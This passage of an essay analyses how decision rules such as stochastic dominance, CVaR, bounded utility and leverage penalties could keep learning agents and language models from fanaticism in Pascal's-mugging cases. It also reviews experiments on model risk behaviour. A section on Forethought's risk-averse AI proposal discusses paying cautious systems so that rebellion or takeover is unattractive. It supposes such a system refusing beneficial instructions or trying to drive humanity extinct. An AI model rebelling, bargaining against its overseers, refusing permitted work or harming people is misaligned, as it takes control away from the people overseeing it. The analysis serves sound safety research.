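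The program can check all the possible totals exactly. Between any two neighboring particle values, the sign of the difference between the two chances depends on a quadratic in e^(x/b), so the program only has to solve one quadratic for each gap. The sign doesn't change anywhere below the lowest particle value or anywhere above the highest.

This works only if the program stores the background as a formula. If it used a million random draws instead, Steady would be certain to get at least the lowest draw plus 4, but Bold might get only the lowest draw plus 2, so Bold could never dominate, however wide the background was.

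### The second rule

Whether the agent resists fanaticism depends on the second rule. If that rule maximizes expected return, removing dominated actions doesn't change the agent's choice. A dominated action always has a lower expected return than the action that dominates it, so step 3 never removes the action with the highest expected return, and the agent pays the mugger as before. If the second rule picks at random among the remaining actions, the agent pays half the time when neither paying nor refusing dominates.

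Averaging the worst quarter of returns avoids this, but it can produce circular preferences. Let b be 10, and add a long shot that returns 1 million with probability 0.1% and 3 otherwise.

| Choice between | What the agent takes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steady and Bold | Bold | Bold dominates |
| Steady and the long shot | Steady | Worst quarter averages 4 against 3 |
| Bold and the long shot | The long shot | Worst quarter averages 3 against 2 |

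If all three options are available, the agent discards Steady and then, following its cautious second rule, takes the long shot. If Bold had been missing, it would have chosen Steady over the long shot.

The problem is that dominance takes the background into account and the second rule doesn't. A designer can fix this by scoring the total, background included, with a rule that always gives a dominating option the higher score. One such rule uses the expected value of a bounded, increasing utility function. Step 3 then never changes the final choice, but it still helps in planning because it lets a program discard branches before anyone has chosen a utility function.

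### Planning backwards

A planner that looks several steps ahead usually works from the last decision to the first. It can discard a dominated branch immediately if replacing that branch with the branch that dominates it always improves the whole plan.

First-order dominance has this property. The chance that a plan reaches some level is a weighted average of its chances in each state it might lead to, so raising the chance in one state can't lower the average. After adding a fixed reward r, a branch reaches x if it reached x − r before, and after multiplying by γ, it reaches x if it reached x/γ before. A branch with better chances at every level therefore keeps its advantage after both steps. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses the same fact about averages to show that if training a language model improves the distribution of answer quality for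 each prompt, it also improves the distribution over all prompts.

An agent that checks each decision separately can still follow a dominated plan. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive in one of two rooms. The first offers a choice between 2 for certain and a coin flip for 5 or nothing, and the second offers a choice between 3 for certain and the same coin flip. Neither option dominates the other in either room. But taking the 2 in the first room and flipping the coin in the second is dominated by flipping in the first and taking the 3 in the second. Both plans have a one-quarter chance of 5 and a one-quarter chance of nothing, but the rest of the time the first plan gives 2 and the second gives 3. To follow the rules against dominated strategies, a planner has to compare whole plans.

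### Discounting with the background added at the end

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, study when backward planning works for objectives that score return distributions. They prove that backward planning can fail if the objective lacks either of two properties. "Indifference to mixtures" means that if one set of distributions scores at least as high as another from every starting state, it still does when the starting state is random. "Indifference to γ" means that multiplying two returns by the discount factor γ never reverses their ranking. Stochastic dominance ranks only some pairs of distributions, but without background uncertainty it has both properties.

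Now suppose the program adds the background once, after it has calculated the discounted return. Mixing still causes no trouble. But a choice t steps ahead adds only γᵗ times its own return to the total, so the program has to compare

γᵗ × return + background

which gives the same verdict as comparing return + background/γᵗ. Relative to a later choice, the background is wider.

With a Laplace background, this can only make dominance easier. A wider Laplace distribution is equivalent to a narrower one plus more independent uncertainty, and adding independent uncertainty never undoes dominance. Normal and Cauchy distributions also have this property, but others may not. Suppose option A pays 1 with probability 2/3 and 3 otherwise, while option B pays 2 with probability 2/3 and 0 otherwise. If the background adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, A dominates B. If the same choice comes one step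 later and γ is ½, the background in effect adds 0 or 2. B then has a 5/6 chance of a total of at least 2, while A has only a 2/3 chance, so A no longer dominates.

Even a Laplace background can make the agent inconsistent over time. With b = 2 and γ = 0.99, an agent choosing now may take either Steady or Bold. If the choice is 58 steps away, the effective scale is about 3.58, which is wide enough for Bold to dominate, so the agent has to plan to take Bold. But if the program restarts its discounting at every step, Steady will be permissible again when the agent reaches the choice, and its second rule will choose it.

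The program can prevent this by counting the steps that have passed. Ávila Pires and colleagues track past rewards in a similar way. Their agent keeps a number called its stock, and at each step it adds the new reward and divides the result by γ. An unknown background can be treated as an unknown starting stock, which the division then widens at the right rate. The known part of the stock shifts every total equally, so it doesn't affect dominance, but a second rule based on bounded utility needs it.

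It would be a mistake to enter the background as a reward at the end of the episode, because discounting would shrink it. In a 103-step episode with γ = 0.99, a background with b = 10 would be equivalent at the first step to one with b ≈ 3.55, which is slightly too narrow for Bold to dominate Steady.

### Why the number of plans grows

Suppose a planner has two actions, each of which can lead to either of two states, and it has kept n undominated plans for each state. It can combine any plan for the first state with any plan for the second, which makes n² combinations for each action and 2n² plans to consider one step earlier. Starting from two plans per state, the number rises to 8, 128, 32,768 and then more than 2 billion, unless some plans dominate others.

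In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) measured how much pruning helps. They generated random problems with two rewards and used a program to learn the set of policies that no other single policy dominates. A second round of pruning removes the policies in this set that a random mixture of others dominates.

| Problem | States | Actions | Steps | Average undominated policies | Share left after pruning by mixtures | Average time to learn the set |
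|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 96% | 1 minute |
| Medium | 10 | 3 | 5 | 372 | 61% | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| Large | 15 | 4 | 7 | 639 | 53% | 17 hours |

Even the large problem is tiny by the standards of modern reinforcement learning. The program also had to merge similar distributions to limit its sets' size, so it may have lost some undominated policies. In the large problem, keeping only the policies with undominated expected rewards would have cut the final set to about 3% of its size. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (2026) develops backward planning for this simpler case, in which the planner keeps sets of expected values instead of distributions.

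These problems are harder than the ones a fanatic faces, since one policy is less likely to dominate another when there are two rewards. Wide background uncertainty also helps with a single reward, because the planner can then discard most ordinary gambles with lower expected returns. Long shots with low enough probabilities will remain among its options however far ahead it looks, unless discounting makes the effective background wide enough for dominance to settle the choice.

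### Systems that use dominance

Researchers have built several learning systems around stochastic dominance, mostly to make them more cautious. Martin and colleagues used second-order dominance only to choose actions while a program gathered training data, and the policy it was learning still maximized expected return. When no action dominated all the others, the program chose at random among those with the highest expected return. In a grid world beside a cliff, two routes had equal expected returns, but the rewards on one varied slightly. With 16 particles for each distribution, the program came to prefer the predictable route. It also fell off the cliff less often during training than programs that judged each action by the average of a fixed fraction of its worst outcomes.

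Often no option dominates all the others, so Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, look for a policy that no other policy dominates by more than a small margin. Their program repeatedly searches for a policy that dominates its current one, and stops when it finds none. In a similar cliff world, its policy and one from a standard method both had an expected return of about 0.48, but its policy was less likely to fall.

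Dominance can also constrain a program that otherwise maximizes expected return. Dai and colleagues looked for the investment portfolio with the highest expected return among those that dominate a benchmark. In a test with eight assets and 22 years of data, the benchmark was an equal split, with an expected return of 10.6% a year. The best portfolio under first-order dominance, the stricter constraint, had an expected return of only 10.65%, compared with 11.00% under second-order dominance.

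Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, apply first-order dominance to language models. One model scores each answer for harm, and training pushes a second model's distribution of harm scores below that of a reference model. The scoring model rated 97% of answers safe when training emphasized the most harmful answers, 92% when training weighted the whole distribution equally, and 93% for an earlier method that limits only average harm. The training target adds up the improvements across the distribution but doesn't subtract the places where scores got worse, so a model can meet it without dominating the reference.

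In *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026) use dominance to infer rewards from an expert's behavior. Their program looks for rewards under which the expert's return distribution dominates the learner's, then trains a policy that maximizes the average of the worst 5% of returns. On a simulated running robot, the policy scored 3,469 against the expert's 3,540, while a program that copied the expert's actions scored 2,828.

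None of these systems was built to test fanaticism, and none includes background uncertainty. The risks they faced were also far from remote. In Wu and colleagues' robot tests, for example, a robot that moved too fast or leaned too far had a 10% chance of a penalty. Second-order dominance, which most of the systems use, would not make an agent refuse the mugger, because an option can second-order dominate another only if its expected return is at least as high. A safe bet therefore never dominates a long shot with a higher expected value.

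### What samples cannot settle

A test with much smaller probabilities would soon need too many samples to be practical. If an event hasn't happened in n independent runs, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, so concluding that the probability is below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion runs in which the event never happens. The sampling error in Cen and colleagues' method shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes a hundred times as many samples.

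To keep the calculation manageable, Cen and colleagues check dominance only over a chosen interval, which can give the wrong answer when there is a background. Suppose Steady and Bold have a normal background with a standard deviation of 10, and the program checks totals from −20 to 40. Bold has the better chance at all of them, so the program reports that Bold dominates. But Steady has the better chance below about −23, so Bold doesn't dominate.

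More data about the background wouldn't necessarily help. Suppose one program uses a normal background and another uses one of Pomatto and colleagues' near-normal ones. Both backgrounds could fit the same million observations equally well, and the programs could still give different answers about whether an action is permissible.

Programmers often deal with sampling error by ignoring small differences, but this changes the decision rule by accidentally introducing small-probability discounting, along with its problems. Suppose a program treats any difference in probability below 10⁻⁶ as zero. A long shot with a 10⁻⁹ chance of success then appears to have no advantage over a safe bet, so the program concludes that the safe bet dominates. The agent must then refuse a long shot that true dominance would have left optional.

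Rounding can have the same effect. Standard double-precision arithmetic can store 10⁻²⁰, but it rounds 1 − 10⁻²⁰ to 1. A program that adds up probabilities starting from the worst outcome therefore loses the tiny probability of the mugger's prize, while one that starts from the best outcome keeps it.

### Choosing a background

The designer has to choose the tails, because observation can't determine them. The width and the shape of the tails matter, but the center of the background doesn't, because moving it shifts every total by the same amount.

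An agent could use uncertainty that it really has. A warehouse robot's score might include the results of 10,000 other robots, which its choices don't affect. But if each robot's reward has upper and lower limits, so does the sum, and a background with a lower limit can't make Bold dominate Steady. Heavy tails would have to come from uncertainty about the model, such as not knowing how many people the robots' work affects.

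The designer could instead invent a background and use its width to control the agent. For example, setting the Laplace scale b to 1 million lets the agent turn down a long shot for a sure gain of 1 if the long shot's chance is below about one in a million, but still requires it to take most ordinary gambles with higher expected returns.

An invented background makes the agent's behavior easier to predict but removes the main argument for the rule. Tarsney's reason for accepting the even-odds gamble is that it actually raises the chance of reaching any given total. If the background is invented, the gamble raises those chances only in the designer's formula, and an agent that cares about avoiding the worst outcome still has a reason to prefer Steady.

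## Can discounting, bounded rewards and penalized priors be built into a learning agent?

Bounded utility is the easiest of these remedies to build, and many programs already use a crude form of it, reward clipping. Tail discounting is harder because an agent that plans one step at a time will abandon its own plans unless it keeps extra records. A leverage penalty requires a measure of how much the agent could affect under each hypothesis, and it is unclear whether anyone has built one into a working planner. Each remedy can also make an agent neglect small chances of catastrophe.

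### What experience leaves out

An agent that learns from experience often ignores small probabilities without any rule telling it to. Suppose a gamble pays 10 million with a probability of one in a million and otherwise nothing, while the alternative pays 5 for certain. The gamble has an expected value of 10. If the agent tries it 100,000 times and averages the results, its chance of winning at least once is

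1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

| Wins in 100,000 trials | Chance | Estimated value of the gamble | What the agent then prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 | The sure 5 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 100 | The gamble |
| 2 or more | 0.5% | 200 or more | The gamble |

About nine agents in ten reject the gamble, as a discounter would, and the rest overvalue it at least tenfold. Agents that give extra weight to recent results can overreact even more. If an agent moves its estimate 1% of the way toward each new result, one win raises the estimate from 0 to 100,000, and it then takes 986 losses in a row to bring the estimate below 5.

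Designers can make a simulator produce a rare event more often than it would naturally occur. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, do this to estimate how often autonomous systems fail, because ordinary sampling is inefficient when failures are extremely rare. *FIRE* (2022) builds the idea into a program that learns how to move computing tasks when servers may fail. If a failure has a true probability of 10⁻⁶ and the simulator produces it 10% of the time, the program multiplies each update from a failure by 10⁻⁵ to correct for the difference. The method works only for events the designer has thought of and can assign a probability to.

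A planner with an explicit model can take into account an event it has never seen, and a language model can pick up an improbable hypothesis from one sentence in its prompt. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models the same gambles both as stated probabilities and as lists of 20 or 100 past results. Models trained for mathematical reasoning chose much the same way in both cases, while ordinary conversational models often changed their choices. With a one-in-a-million prize, only about one in 10,000 lists of 100 results would include a win, so a model shown only such a list would almost never learn of the prize, whereas a mugger can describe it in words.

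### A plan that the agent will abandon

Tail discounting is a problem for a planner because an outcome that starts in the ignored tail can become likely later.

Suppose a delivery drone ignores the best and worst 1% of outcomes and has a 1.5% chance of meeting a storm. Without a storm, it delivers its parcel, for a return of 10. In a storm, it can turn back, for a return of 0, or press on, with an even chance of delivering the parcel (a return of 10) or crashing (a return of −1,000).

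| Plan for a storm | Returns as seen at departure | Value at departure | Value once in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press on | 99.25% chance of 10, 0.75% chance of −1,000 | 10 | −495 |
| Turn back | 98.5% chance of 10, 1.5% chance of 0 | 9.95 | 0 |

At departure, the drone plans to press on, because the risk of a crash is small enough to ignore, while the chance of returning empty-handed is slightly too large. Once the storm arrives, a crash has a probability of 50% and the drone turns back. By ordinary expected value, turning back is the better plan even at departure, at 9.85 against about 2.4 for pressing on. Yet the drone would have given up 0.04 at departure to disable its ability to turn back. Kosonen's money pump exploits the same kind of reversal.

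Researchers call this time inconsistency. They have mostly studied it for conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of a fixed fraction of the worst returns, such as the worst 5%. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) describes CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation and notes that the best policy under it may depend on the agent's whole history. Recalculating CVaR at every step doesn't solve the problem, because reapplying the same measure to the remaining payoff can itself produce inconsistent evaluations, as *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out.

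### Three repairs and what they cost

The simplest repair is commitment, or resolute choice, but it has the drawback that Kosonen points out. In a storm, the drone must accept an even chance of losing 1,000 for the sake of 10.

Another repair is to keep a running total of past rewards, like the stock that Ávila Pires and colleagues use. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott introduced this method for CVaR in 2011. It relies on the fact that, for some level b, the policy with the best CVaR also maximizes the expected value of

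min(total return, b)

For a fixed cutoff b, the program can plan backward in the ordinary way, as long as it tracks the reward already earned. It therefore solves the planning problem for different values of b and keeps the best result. Tail discounting would need a second cutoff for the worst outcomes, which would make the search harder.

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains that the agent uses the running total to determine how its present choice affects the return distribution as seen from the start. The method is therefore a form of commitment, and a drone that used it to follow tail discounting would still fly into the storm. The method also makes learning harder. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) reports that the learning signal becomes sparse and that programmers often resort to capping rewards by rule of thumb. A related method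 tracks the agent's current risk level instead of its past rewards, and *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* calls the usual practice of training one policy for all risk levels "structurally flawed".

The remaining repair applies the risk rule separately at each step to the values of the possible next states. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) calls a risk measure time consistent if, whenever two plans have the same immediate loss and one is certain to be rated at least as good as the other at the next step, the measure also rates that plan at least as good now. Under mild conditions, every such measure consists of one-step measures nested inside each other, so consistency leaves little alternative to applying the rule step by step.

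Nesting works for the drone. From the beginning, it plans to turn back at the storm, so it values the storm at 0. But on a journey of 100 legs with a 0.9% chance of a crash on each, the drone ignores the risk on every leg, although its chance of crashing somewhere is about 60%. Judging whole policies solved this problem for the manager who cut safety checks, but a nested rule can't judge whole policies.

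Nested CVaR has the opposite fault. A disaster that requires a worst-5% outcome at each of three steps has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, but an agent that looks only at the worst 5% at each step treats it as certain. According to *Burning RED* (2024), measures of the whole return are easy to interpret but usually inconsistent over time, while nested measures can be consistent but are hard to interpret.

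### Clipped rewards and bounded estimates

An agent that maximizes the expected utility of its total return doesn't have this problem. Its preference between turning back and pressing on is the same at departure as in the storm. It may still need a running total. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) notes that Bäuerle and Ulrich Rieder extended that method to increasing utility functions in 2014.

Reward clipping is a cruder version of bounded utility. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 program for playing Atari games, counted every positive reward as 1 and every negative reward as −1, so the same training settings could work for many games. Clipping also stops a mugger who promises one enormous reward, because the agent would count that reward as 1.

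Clipping each reward at 1 is a severe distortion, because the program can no longer distinguish large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost at least 200, but both count as 1 after clipping. An agent with clipped rewards also prefers two rewards of 1 to a single reward of 1,000, so it can reject a much larger total that is certain. A smooth limit on the total v, such as v/(v + c), never reverses the order of two certain totals.

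A designer might instead limit the agent's estimates of value, but then it matters whether the program clips before or after averaging. Take the mugger's 10⁻²⁰ chance of 10³⁰ lives and a limit of 100:

- If the program clips the prize first, the offer is worth 10⁻²⁰ × 100 = 10⁻¹⁸.
- If it averages first, the offer is worth 10¹⁰, which the program then clips to 100, the highest value possible.

If the agent averages possible returns before applying the limit, the limit gives no protection, and the agent values the mugger's offer the same as a sure return of 100. C51 avoids this because it restricts returns to a grid with a maximum value before averaging them.

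Clipping at every planning step causes a different problem. Suppose the limit is 10 and there is no discounting. If the agent will lose 5 and then gain 15, the program clips the future gain to 10 and subtracts 5, which gives a value of 5. If the gain comes first, the program adds 15 to −5, which gives 10. The agent will therefore give up some reward to get the gain first, even though both orders total 10.

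### What a leverage penalty would require

To apply a leverage penalty, a planner needs an explicit list of hypotheses about the world, with a weight for each. The theoretical agent AIXI has such a list, but a program that only averages past returns does not, and a language model's beliefs aren't stored in a form that a designer could easily reweight.

The planner also needs a measure of influence. One candidate is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the worst under a given hypothesis. A program can calculate this in a small simulated world by solving the planning problem twice for each hypothesis, but a realistic world has far too many possible policies, so the program has to rely on estimates.

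Reinforcement learning researchers already use a measure called empowerment, which is how much an agent's actions can determine what it later observes. It doesn't work here because it depends on the number of distinguishable futures, not their importance. A button gives the agent one bit of empowerment whether it saves one life or 10³⁰ lives.

With the best-to-worst measure, changing the prior has the same effect on choices as changing the values. Let w be the weight of a hypothesis given the evidence so far, V(a) the value of action a if the hypothesis is true, and I the agent's influence under it. The penalized agent ranks actions by the sum, over all hypotheses, of

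(w / I) × V(a) = w × (V(a) / I)

The left side divides the weight by I, while the right side keeps the weight unchanged and rescales the values so that the best and worst policies are always one unit apart. A designer could therefore let the agent keep ordinary beliefs and rescale the values under each hypothesis, but the agent would still act like Pascal's muggle, whatever it believed about dark energy.

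This drawback would also appear in ordinary engineering. A machine that controls a dam above a city of one million people might initially assign a 99% probability to its valve being connected and a 1% probability to running on a test rig, where its actions make a difference equivalent to one life. Dividing the first weight by a million reduces the probability that the valve is real to about 1 in 10,000. When a flood warning arrives, the machine then calculates that 99 expected lives are at stake instead of 990,000. It would need about 20 more bits of evidence to recover its original confidence. Its engineers could probably supply that evidence, but they would have to realize that the machine needed it.

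### Ignored catastrophes

A safety system exists largely to prevent events that probably won't happen. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a forum post, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against risks of about one in a million. An agent that ignores every chance below that level would, to save a dollar, accept a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, which is 800 expected deaths.

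A lower limit on utility has a similar effect. Suppose an agent scores losses with the function v/(|v| + c), where c is one million lives. Losing a million people then has a utility of −0.5 and losing eight billion has −0.9999, so the agent treats extinction as about twice as bad as the smaller disaster. It would accept the one-in-ten-million chance of extinction in return for a benefit worth a tenth of a life. Reward clipping distinguishes even less between losses, because a dropped parcel and a fatal accident both count as −1.

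The obvious response is to ignore small chances of gain and keep small chances of loss, which requires a baseline that separates gains from losses. Deflecting an asteroid is a gain if the baseline is being hit by it, but only avoids a loss if the baseline is the world as it is today. If the baseline determines whether the agent counts a one-in-a-billion chance, the designer has to choose a baseline for every task.

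Conditional value at risk (CVaR) treats very good and very bad outcomes differently without needing a baseline, because it averages only the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work that used CVaR to reduce rare harmful answers, and reports training a single model whose caution the user can adjust. An agent that maximizes the average of its worst 5% of outcomes always prefers a sure gain to a long shot, however large the prize. But it also gives each loss within that 5% twenty times the weight an expected-value maximizer would, which makes it more vulnerable to a mugger's threats. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing 10³⁰ lives counts as a loss of 2 × 10¹¹ lives instead of 10¹⁰. And although the agent would spend heavily to remove a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction, it would spend nothing on a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping otherwise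 certain extinction.

Rules that keep the full tail of bad outcomes can still be right for a narrow task where the possible losses have a known limit and nobody can invent larger ones. But they leave an agent that considers open-ended hypotheses fanatical about losses.

### Paying cautious machines to cooperate

The most developed proposal of this kind is Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which recommends training AI systems to be cautious about their own money and computing power. The aim is to make rebellion unattractive to a system that turns out to have the wrong goals. The suggested utility function for wealth w, in dollars, is

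u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, because the agent's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is.

Suppose a system thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the universe and would otherwise leave it with nothing. It also thinks there is a 51% chance that humans would pay it as promised for cooperating. A system that maximizes expected resources would demand most of the universe. The CARA system would cooperate for about $394, because that already gives it a utility of 0.98 and the whole universe would give it at most 1. At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day. The bargain fails if the system is more confident of winning than of being paid.

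This function makes the agent very resistant to promises. The agent prefers a sure $5 to any prize whose probability is at most 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 4.9%. But the function has no lower limit, so the agent is fanatical about losses. It would pay $618 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000, and it would give a mugger $5 to avoid a 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing $4,310. A system that owns only a few hundred dollars and can't go into debt can't lose that much, which is a good reason to keep the payments small.

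Forethought recognizes a related danger when the system also cares about something larger, such as human welfare. It might refuse a very beneficial instruction because of a tiny added risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent a worse fate. Part of the answer is that the system could spend its pay on making a disaster less bad, which it values almost as much as preventing one. If it expects to be able to do that in a fraction q of disasters, it will tolerate an instruction that multiplies the risk by up to about

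1 / (1 − q)

At q = 90% the factor is 10, and a factor of 1,000 requires q = 99.9%. Forethought concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem and advises companies not to combine CARA with the unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare.

CARA has practical advantages for a designer. A CARA agent that rejects each of several independent gambles also rejects all of them together, so the argument that a long series of choices favors maximizing expected value does not apply to it. Forethought adds that independent background risk never changes a CARA agent's choices, so trainers needn't know what else the agent owns or expects. This holds only while expected utilities are finite, as with the very cautious agents in Pomatto and colleagues' argument, and a Laplace background with a scale of $100 or more makes them infinite.

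### How language models choose now

No published experiment appears to have offered language models the mugger's bargain. The closest test uses the St. Petersburg game. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. At the more random of two settings, 26 models named a finite price, with a median of $10. At the other setting, 25 did, with a median of $20. People also tend to offer small amounts.

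The low bids don't seem to come from a stable aversion to long shots. When the game stopped after 20 tosses, its expected value was $21, and at least 25 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure at either setting. The shorter game can never pay more than the original, so many models offered more for a worse game. They apparently fall back on a modest number when the sum is infinite and calculate when it is finite, as it is in Pascal's mugging.

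Other experiments suggest that newer models increasingly maximize expected value. The trend was the opposite among the older models tested in *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), where more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, such as whether to take a 0.1% chance of $5,000 or a sure $5. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six questions, compared with one for the earlier Claude 2. Ge and colleagues found that models with mathematical training behave much more like expected value maximizers than conversational models do, which may explain why the trend has since reversed.

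Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, measured the reversal with a gamble that paid 20 tokens or nothing at even odds. They varied a sure alternative from 5 to 15 tokens to find the amount at which each model was indifferent between the two. This amount rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which they count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Their benchmark uses only even odds, and they say gambles with a very low chance of an extreme result need further study.

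Training can change a language model's attitudes to risk. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to follow the constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility function in low-stakes gambles, then tested it on gambles with astronomical stakes.

| Training method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
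|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity | 39% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Learning from worked answers | About 70% |

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, but the model still avoids the safe option about 30% of the time, so it is not a reliable safeguard.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they had read it. When they changed the format of the questions, their best versions of two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on worked examples or answer pairs. On the two Gemma models, those older methods did as well or better. One Gemma model became too cautious near the point of indifference, and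 all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

A sample question from this research shows how far it is from Pascal's mugging. A model with $70,000 chooses between two gambles:

| Option | Chance of winning | Prize | Chance of losing $70,000 | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 86% | $28,000 | 14% | $14,280 |
| Bold | 78% | $890,000 | 22% | $678,800 |

At these stakes, the CARA function makes the size of either prize almost irrelevant, so the right answer is the option with the smaller chance of losing everything. A model could score well here by learning to pick the more likely prize. That habit would also make it turn down the mugger's promise, but we couldn't infer from it what the model would do if the mugger made a threat.
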